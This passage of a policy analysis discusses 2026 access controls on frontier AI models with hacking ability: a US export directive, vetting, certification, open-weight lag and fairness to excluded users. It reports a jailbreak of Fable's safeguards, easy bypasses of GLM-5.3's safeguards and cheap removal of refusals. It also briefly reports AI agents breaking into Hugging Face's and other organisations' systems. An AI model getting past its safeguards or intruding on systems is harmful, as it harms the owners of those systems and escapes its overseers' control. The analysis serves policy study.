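The immediate trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards with a prompt and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what people could already do with other models.

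Anthropic had every reason to play the report down. But Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former chief security officer at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models didn't also pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had any factual basis. (Stamos also works for an AI security company, so he has some commercial interest in the field.)

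The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) disagrees in part. It thinks the public record does support a finding of risk from foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported ability to attack computers. But it thinks using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, is unprecedented.

Stamos was assessing what the bypass of Fable added, while Mayer Brown considers the most dangerous things the models could do. Those capabilities were easiest to reach in Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use. The better argument for the directive therefore applied to the model that already had tighter access control.

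Nationality was also a poor way to sort users. Under the letter's terms, a Canadian engineer repairing a hospital's software would have lost access, while a US citizen planning a theft could have kept it. The directive would score very low on Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio because it blocked so much legitimate use for each attacker it might have stopped. Lutnick probably restricted access by nationality because he could do so quickly under export law, not because anyone had found that foreigners misuse AI more often.

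### The approved customers and the general releases

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. It is easier to approve a short list of known defenders than the general public, even if the defenders' model has weaker safeguards.

On the same day, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Trump's administration approved the first customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts it more mildly, saying that the government had asked for a limited start and that OpenAI had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI didn't name the roughly 20 customers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had turned anybody down.

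The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, evaluated Sol before its wider release, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) points out that a government-curated access list went further than the voluntary review in the June order. OpenAI wrote that it didn't believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. It had agreed to the process as a short-term step towards releasing the model widely within weeks.

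Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got access. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his letter, under which the models no longer need export licences. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

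To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, users got a more restrictive service for very little extra security. The government's early access may prove more useful.

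It isn't clear how much control the government kept. In mid-July CNBC reported that officials were now deciding which organisations could join new launches, through a programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays that report and the White House's reply that participation is voluntary. Quartz (2026) says more cautiously that the administration is moving to take control. The White House (2026) announcement describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for receiving and patching software flaws. By October, Anthropic was reviewing applicants for its highest access tier jointly with the government.

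In August the White House told reporters it had no plans to publish the rules for the voluntary review, so only companies that might take part would see the details. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller AI companies were also unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

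### Comparing the deciders

A developer, a government or an independent body could make these decisions, and each would bring different strengths:

| | Developer | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Knows its model, safeguards and customers best | Knows more about foreign threats, but needs developers' help to test models | Can compare developers, if they let it in |
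| Speed | Can change access almost immediately | Can order a cutoff within hours, but may take weeks to lift it | Likely to be slower than a developer |
| Accountability | To owners, customers and courts | To voters, legislators and courts, if they can see what it did | To whoever licenses it |
| Conflict of interest | Earns money from access | Buys and uses the models itself | Depends on who pays it |

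The June episode shows that decisions about access can go badly when the government and the developer each have only part of the relevant information. The government had a report of a bypass but apparently hadn't checked whether ordinary models could do the same things. Anthropic could run that comparison but couldn't see intelligence about who might be trying to obtain its models. If the two had shared what they knew before the letter went out, they might have agreed on the new classifier without shutting anything down.

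Governments are in principle more accountable than companies, but much of that accountability depends on their publishing what they decide and why. Soon after the directive, the law journal Just Security noted that the government had not released the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The text reached the public through the press. On 18 June, members of the House asked which laws Lutnick had relied on, whether he had followed a required public notice process, and what facts supported the finding of risk (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A month later, after the controls had ended, S&P Global (2026) reported the testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls. He said other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

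The courts offer another check. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. That argument isn't frivolous. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the provider had exported anything, and describes as odd Lutnick's citation of a rule specific to military intelligence. But lawsuits are slow, so they offer little help to someone who needs a model this week.

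Developers are accountable mainly to their customers and owners. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Anthropic joined the Nasdaq in November after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. A company may open access too early to earn revenue, or cite security to exclude a rival's researchers. Its decisions can also be hard for applicants to understand. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some security researchers don't know exactly what kind of access a developer has given them.

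The government also has conflicts of interest. Before the directive, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk in a dispute over the use of AI in war, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. Because the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the dispute influenced Lutnick. RUSI also worries about developers negotiating with Washington one at a time. A company may accept terms it considers unjustified because the government is a valuable customer or because it fears the consequences of refusing.

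### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The code, as published in July 2025, gives staged access as an example of a safety mitigation, such as first limiting an API to vetted users and then widening access as monitoring results come in. Vetting is therefore a recognised way to meet the duty, but providers can choose other measures.

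The EU's AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and bring in independent experts under Articles 91 and 92 of the act. Under Article 93, the European Commission can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. RUSI's main objection to the US order is that, unlike with powers such as these, its legal basis is not public. Europe's rules also have gaps. The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the phrase, and RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator.

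The June US order doesn't require developers to vet users, and it gives nobody a right to access that they could enforce against the government. The main state laws on leading models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027), focus on safety plans and incident reports. Neither sets a list of permitted users or prevents a developer from keeping one. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

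Export law is the exception, because Lutnick used it to deny people access. He withdrew the licence requirement for two models, but the department can still send another company the same kind of letter.

Amodei proposed a more regular system on 30 November in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles for legislation:

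- Developers would have to assess risks before release, and also when they start training a new leading model or using it internally.
- The government, or third parties it approves, would test and audit models, and authorities could block release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access close to an employee's.
- A model with much greater capability would have to wait 60 to 90 days before developers used it to improve its successors.
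- Authorities could block training or deployment if a model's safeguards fell short of the standard for its capability.

None of these principles determines who may use a model. Authorities could block a release, but the developer would still formally choose between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it only to vetted users. In practice, a regulator that can block a release can also bargain over the customer list. OpenAI accepted a list in June even though the order gave the government no power to demand one. A law that let regulators block releases but set no rules for bargaining over customers would leave much of Trahan's complaint unaddressed.

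Congress had not enacted the proposal by early December. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which makes new legislation more likely, but Trump has warned that strict rules could slow the country down. Some legislators think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants federal law to set only a minimum, so that states could go further.

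### Independent certification

An independent body could certify models, users or both. For models, it would test whether a capability is dangerous enough to restrict and whether the safeguards work. Amodei's second principle takes this form. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, describes the testers as licensed third parties and adds that companies would stay liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Without that liability, a developer could use a certificate to avoid responsibility.

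Under this kind of certification, whoever gathers the evidence would neither sell the model nor have the power to ban it. In June, an outside tester could have repeated Amazon's prompts on Fable and on eight ordinary models, and told both sides whether Fable provided anything the others didn't. The tester wouldn't have needed secret intelligence. But a certifier needs enough access to find what a developer would prefer it to miss, and developers and evaluators don't yet agree on how much is enough. A tester who depends on a few large companies for fees may also become reluctant to report results they won't like.

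With user certification, a security firm could prove its identity, record and authority to test clients' networks once, and every developer would accept the result. This would reduce the cost of vetting and spare honest applicants from repeating the process. It would also mean that a mistaken decision affected an applicant's access to every developer's systems.

Suppose each of three developers wrongly admits 5% of attackers and wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants, and their errors are independent. An attacker who applies to all three has about a 14% chance of getting at least one model. If one certifier with the same error rates decides for all three, that chance falls to 5%, but a successful attacker gets all three models. An honest applicant's chance of being refused all three models rises from 0.1% to 10%. Shared certification therefore needs a good appeal process more than separate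 vetting does.

The case for an independent certifier so far rests on this kind of reasoning rather than on a record of results. The most sensible first task is probably a narrow one, such as checking claims about a particular jailbreak, where several testers can repeat the same prompts and compare answers. Developers could still cut off an account immediately, and governments could still impose a restriction on an unwilling company.

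### Risky use behind closed doors

A list of approved customers restricts access only outside the company that built the model. Amos Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models out of public view. He writes for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute.

Events in 2026 support him. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own testing, not from a customer, and Anthropic later confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems three times. The June order wouldn't necessarily have applied to the Hugging Face test. Its 30-day period comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so it never begins if a developer keeps a model for itself, though the developer can volunteer to have the model assessed during development.

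Amodei's principles would close part of this gap, since they cover training and internal use, and embedded evaluators could see how staff use a model. Anthropic has also begun to restrict access inside the company by requiring its most sensitive models to run on computers that few employees can reach.

His principles apply to developers, but governments also use these models out of public view. Under the June order, agencies could have a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. The order mentions restrictions on use and disclosure but doesn't specify them. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, also spies on foreign networks, so it has its own reasons to want a model that finds unknown flaws. An outside reviewer with security clearance could check what agencies did with their early access without publishing the details.

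### What a fair decision needs

In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. That is a reasonable standard for developers as well. Meeting it requires at least published criteria, stated reasons, a chance to appeal and an end date.

There can be good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. If the NSA published its test problems, developers could train on them and attackers could learn which flaws interest the agency. But the NSA could publish a description of the abilities that make a model "covered" and keep the problems secret, much as OpenAI publishes its definition of "Critical" without publishing every test.

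Criteria for jailbreaks are harder to set because, as Anthropic points out, there is no agreed scale for their severity. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first criterion. The scale also needs a cutoff score at which a government may act, because without one, two officials could agree on a jailbreak's score and still disagree about whether to pull the model. Someone other than the companies drafting the scale should set that cutoff, because those companies sell the models it would affect.

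Written reasons let the other side correct mistakes. If Lutnick had described the bypass in his letter, Anthropic could have answered with its comparison the next day instead of first having to work out what he meant. If the evidence is secret, the decider can give the company a summary and show the full version to a reviewer with clearance. Written reasons also help when a developer turns down a security firm. If the developer writes, "You didn't show permission from the owners of the systems you test," the firm knows what to fix.

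An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the first decision and who looks at better evidence. Repeating the same check would help attackers, because an attacker with a 5% chance of passing once has almost a 10% chance of passing at least once in two independent tries. A reviewer could instead call the applicant's clients or ask for a signed contract. If that corrected four out of five wrongful refusals, the certifier in the earlier example would shut out 2% of honest applicants instead of 10%.

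None of this has to delay an urgent decision. If officials learn that a foreign agency is using a model in an attack, they can cut off access first and explain afterwards. A workable law might make such an order lapse after two weeks unless the government had published its reasons and a reviewer had agreed to extend it.

Longer restrictions need an end date because the facts behind them change. In the invented example at the start, a restriction stopped doing more good than harm once L, the share of attackers who get access despite it, reached 0.35. If L begins at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 a month as other ways of getting the capability appear, it reaches 0.35 in three months. If the restriction has to be renewed before then, whoever renews it has to check whether it still works. If it lasts "until further notice", the people shut out have to prove that it no longer works, usually without seeing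 the evidence.

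## Open weights and how long a restriction can last

How long a restriction can last depends mostly on how soon people can get the same capability elsewhere without vetting. Open-weight models are the most likely source, because anyone can download them. Rival companies' hosted models can also undermine a restriction, but those companies can choose to vet their users.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

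Once a model's weights are public, the provider's access controls no longer apply to downloaded copies, and a government can do little about those copies either. The European Commission can tell a provider to recall a model, but the provider can't delete files from thousands of private computers.

A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but they are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Many users don't even need to do this themselves, because other people share altered copies online. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the technology ethicist Catherine Flick points out that these alterations don't make a model more capable, but only make it answer questions it used to refuse. A developer deciding whether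 to publish a model should therefore assume that attackers will be able to use all its capabilities, and test it with the refusals removed.

Even a careful test covers only the version the developer tested. Others can retrain the published model, combine it with another one or give it new tools, and nobody has to test the result before using it. If a provider lets customers retrain a hosted model, they can sometimes remove its refusals too, but the provider can detect this and withdraw their access.

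A Chinese company, Z.ai, tried to combine open weights with access controls in August 2026. It said it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the model. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. The company added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But people who run their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, so the training is the only safeguard certain to come with the weights.

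GLM-5.3's safeguards don't seem to have been much of an obstacle. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The paper was published for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that the safeguards on earlier open models hardly interfered with its hacking tests.

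### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out on 4 November. It scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. An estimate made on the day of a release will therefore be shorter than one made a month later, unless a better open model comes out in between.

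Other estimates measure different things. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score for general ability. Epoch's estimate the previous autumn was about three months (*Open-weight models*). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) cover only hacking. Tom's Hardware also mentions an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

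| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, averaged since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading closed US models and their open-weight competitors | Just over 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
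| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of the best open model, against closed models open to the public | 93 days (64 at release) |

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out. But British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models on offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A developer who relies on the lag in general ability could therefore drop a restriction on hacking too soon.

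Hacking itself covers several abilities. On AISI's 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On the simulated company network with 32 steps, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has trouble sustaining a long plan.

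These estimates of the lag are imprecise. Epoch's index gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was eight months old at the time, and the top is above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Much of this uncertainty may affect all the models in the same way, in which case the gap between them is more certain than the range suggests. Even so, the difference between a four-month lag and a five-month lag is too small to plan around.

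The choice of tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of a four-month estimate, the real lag would be nearly eight months. But the post also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may serve a degraded version.

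A restriction gives vetted defenders a head start, which lasts from when they get a model until anyone can download one that is about as good. Raschka's figures miss part of this period because he counts only closed models that the public can use. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Fasano and colleagues treat the arrival of GLM-5.3, about five months later, as the end of that head start.

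The lead of restricted models ended sooner for some abilities than for others. By Z.ai's own unverified figures, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the newer Mythos 5 on a test of finding known flaws (84.5% to 83.8%). On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. These results support relaxing limits on finding flaws before limits on exploiting them. Anthropic made the same distinction in September when it let the public model Fable 5.1 look for flaws but not write exploits, though it may have had other reasons.

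### What a few months are worth

In a hypothetical example, a developer restricts a new hacking model to vetted defenders, who fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. After t months, they have fixed a share of 1 − 0.85^t of the original flaws. The table also shows the results if they fix 30% a month.

| Head start | Fixed at 15% a month | Fixed at 30% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% | 16% |
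| 2 months | 28% | 51% |
| 4 months | 48% | 76% |
| 7 months | 68% | 92% |

If defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed about half by the time an open model catches up after four months, or about two-thirds if it takes seven. Z.ai's two-week delay would have achieved very little by itself.

Fixing flaws twice as fast for four months does more good than making the restriction last seven months. A developer with spare money might therefore prevent more harm by paying people to write patches than by tightening its vetting. Defenders can also do better than these percentages suggest if they fix the most dangerous flaws first.

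Some defenders have patched very quickly. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it gained access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. But Project Glasswing had about one patch for every 14 flaws after roughly half a year, which would imply a rate of a little over 1% a month. The true rate is probably higher, partly because members found many of the flaws late in the period, but 15% a month still looks optimistic for most organisations.

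A patch also protects people only after they install it. If that takes a month, a four-month head start protects users from 39% of the flaws instead of 48%. That month can be especially dangerous, because attackers can learn from the published fix where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who write patches faster than they deliver them may even help an attacker who has an open model.

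### Using the time to build defences

A temporary restriction lengthens what Helen Toner, in a 2025 essay, calls the adaptation buffer, the period before a capability becomes widely available. But if governments and companies don't use that time to prepare, the restriction delays attacks without making them less harmful.

The time needed to put defenses in place varies widely. A browser company can write and deliver a patch in weeks. A hospital may be unable to update a scanner until the manufacturer approves the change, and a country that wants to stockpile protective masks or require checks on orders for synthetic DNA may need years. A lag of four to seven months could be quite useful for software but far too short for biology. AISI also warns against applying its hacking figures to other capabilities, so the lag in biology may be different.

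Governments can start preparing before a restriction takes effect. In a 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recommended using the abilities of closed models as an early warning of what open models will be able to do. It called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it the "policymaking runway", and wanted the government to track its length. If a closed model showed a dangerous ability in testing, officials could start preparing that week, even if the developer took months to release the model.

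The danger can keep growing after an open model has caught up with a restricted one, because using the capability gets cheaper. A long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. People who can't afford to run the largest open models use them through a hosting company, which could screen requests and close accounts much as the original developer could. A determined attacker wouldn't need a host once a home computer could run a model with the same capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best AI systems within a year or less.

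Hosting companies may therefore extend the buffer against attackers who can't afford their own hardware. Their efforts wouldn't stop well-funded criminals, and a single careless host could undo the work of the others. But vetting a few dozen hosts is much easier than tracking every copy of the weights.

### When the restriction stops paying for itself

As open models improve, a restricted model adds less to what attackers can already do. Legitimate users without access also lose less, because they can use the open models too, but vetting costs the same. In the invented example that introduced the inequality, the restriction prevented $800 million of harm a year, while legitimate users lost $400 million in benefits and vetting cost $250 million.

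Suppose a free model offers everyone a share f of the advantage they would get from the restricted one. The harm avoided falls to $800 million × (1 − f) and the lost benefit to $400 million × (1 − f). The restriction stops being worthwhile when f reaches 0.375, because the harm avoided minus the lost benefit no longer exceeds the cost of vetting. This can happen while the free model is still much less useful than the restricted one.

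Testing from November suggests that restricted models' remaining advantage over open ones is sometimes small. The testing company Vals had models attack simulated company networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a secondhand Russian report, gives average scores of 73% for an open DeepSeek model and 81% for the best OpenAI model, which is available only to trusted partners. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, so an attacker might simply try more often. However, the averages cover only two tests, and a restricted model could still be far better at finding new flaws in well-defended software.

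When one restriction stops being useful, the developer may already have a stronger model that justifies another. Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos Preview within the year. Access controls could end up always covering the newest few months of progress while older abilities become public. That would work only if developers lifted the old restrictions. This cycle would also give defenders a new set of flaws to fix before they had finished fixing the last one.

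### Whether to restrict open weights themselves

A government could try to prolong restrictions by preventing developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models, but this would sacrifice some large benefits. Researchers need weights for some safety work, including some of AISI's. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and a small team can adapt one to a language that the big companies serve badly. Open weights also give users a model that no provider can change or withdraw.

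Open models also create competition. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models. Restrictions on weights would leave more customers dependent on a few companies, which have commercial reasons to favour such restrictions.

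Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the argument should focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds to that already posed by closed models and older tools such as web search. Anyone who wants a restriction should name a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, show what the open model would add, and consider how easily society could defend against the added risk. Help with phishing emails, for example, would probably not justify a restriction.

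The marginal risk test can also support a restriction. The first open model to reach a new level of hacking ability gives attackers something they couldn't have downloaded the day before, whereas the fifth adds very little. Marginal risk is therefore highest when there is the least experience of actual misuse to measure it by.

According to Toh and Jain's summary, a 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues recommends against releasing the most capable models without restrictions. It proposes staged release and gated access, which would keep many of the benefits of openness. For example, a researcher could study the weights under an agreement without the developer giving them to everyone. This arrangement works less well for people who need a model that no company can take away.

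The strongest reason for caution is that a developer can't undo publishing a model's weights, but can still publish a harmless model after keeping it closed for six months. However, waiting protects people only while no equally capable model is available, so waiting is most useful for the developer that is furthest ahead.

Supporters of openness reply that defenders need these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that tools which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right about different defenders,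 since most hospitals lack the expert staff who let Hugging Face put a new model to work within hours.

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They could publish a smaller model and host the larger one, or they could filter dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering is harder to reverse than a trained refusal. A licence that forbids misuse gives much weaker protection, because the developer can't see who breaks it and criminals have little reason to respect it.

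### Policy from 2024 to 2026

NTIA considered these arguments in 2024 and found too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restricting weights at that time or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit. Possible actions ranged from allowing a model only through hosted services to banning its distribution altogether. NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

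That finding is now a poor guide to models that can hack. According to Anthropic, no AI system could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own until Mythos Preview, and less than half a year later an open model could do something similar. NTIA's method still makes sense because it called for officials to look again when the evidence changed.

The US government has done some of the monitoring. Its testing body, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. But the executive order of June 2026 gave officials no power to stop a developer from publishing weights, and the voluntary review that followed reportedly doesn't cover open models so far.

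Officials have instead considered restricting the use of Chinese models. In late July, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House accused Chinese companies of improperly training their models on the answers of American ones. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on US companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Nvidia's chief executive publicised an open letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week.

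Google and OpenAI signed a day late, and @IT doesn't list Anthropic among the signatories. An Anthropic executive, Guillaume Princen, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Other developers' positions are less clear. OpenAI keeps its best models closed but has published the weights for gpt-oss. Meta published its Llama models, then kept Muse Spark closed. Alibaba gave a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the much larger one.

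A ban on using Chinese models would do little to stop misuse, because American companies would obey it but attackers could still download the files. A US ban on publishing weights would also have left attackers with a better Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping Amazon Ergo private. Ergo, the best American open model according to Raschka, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi. NTIA warned in 2024 that limits on weights depend heavily on agreement between countries. They depend on it even more when the leading open models come from outside the country that imposes the limits.

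## What restricted access costs those left out

A restriction affects legitimate users unevenly, but the earlier inequality combines the benefit they lose into a single number, B. In the invented example, 100 million users lose $400 million, an average of $4 each. Most of them never wanted help with an exploit and lose nothing, while a freelance security tester may lose her biggest client. B also excludes some losses. A bank's customers suffer if the bank has to wait for a model that would have found the flaw in its payment system, and people who would never have used the model suffer if those who have it abuse their advantage.

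### Small teams and outside researchers

OpenAI relies on objective checks because it doesn't think it's "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its April 2026 cybersecurity plan extends vetted access to state and local governments and smaller infrastructure providers, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*.

Who gets access still depends heavily on how the checks are designed. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, only organisations can apply for the tiers that allow authorised attack testing. A freelancer who has reported security flaws for twenty years can't apply without joining or founding one. Many open-source maintainers are in a similar position because they volunteer without a company behind them, even when thousands of companies depend on their code.

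Maintainers may not need access to the model if someone else scans their code. OpenAI says its free scanning scheme has reached over 1,000 open-source projects, and that its scanning tool has helped fix more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws. Those projects lose little by not having the strongest model. But they are a tiny share of the open-source software in use, and the rest get nothing from the scheme. Charities have a similar problem. The International Civil Society Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders* asks for them to be included in the networks in which larger organisations share warnings and coordinate their responses, since none of them could afford such defences alone.

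When access is restricted, researchers who study the models can't check developers' claims. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published work and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They found that insufficient access to models often limited research, but that the kind of access needed varied greatly by field. They propose a research API that would give outsiders enough access for their work without giving them the weights.

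*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) looked at six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Testing a model properly means sending it many automated prompts, which can cost more than a university group can afford. Developers may also mistake this testing for abuse and suspend the researcher's account, and few of the six had an adequate appeals process. Since developers chose which researchers to admit, they could favour work that suited their priorities or was less of a commercial threat.

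That study predates the vetting programmes of 2026, and some of its details are surely out of date. Developers now hire outside testers such as Irregular and Gray Swan, and government institutes have tested several leading models. But testers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. This is especially a problem for access controls, because most of the evidence that they work comes from the companies that sell the models. An academic who wanted to measure how many applicants get into a vetted programme under false pretences would probably have to break the provider's rules.

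### Countries that had to wait

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, JPMorganChase was the only bank it named. Two weeks later, several other US banks said they had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was planning to give European and British banks access too, according to CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*. At the end of the month, Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, complained that European banks couldn't test which of their flaws the model would find. He wanted European governments to make an official request to the United States, Canepa reports in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*.

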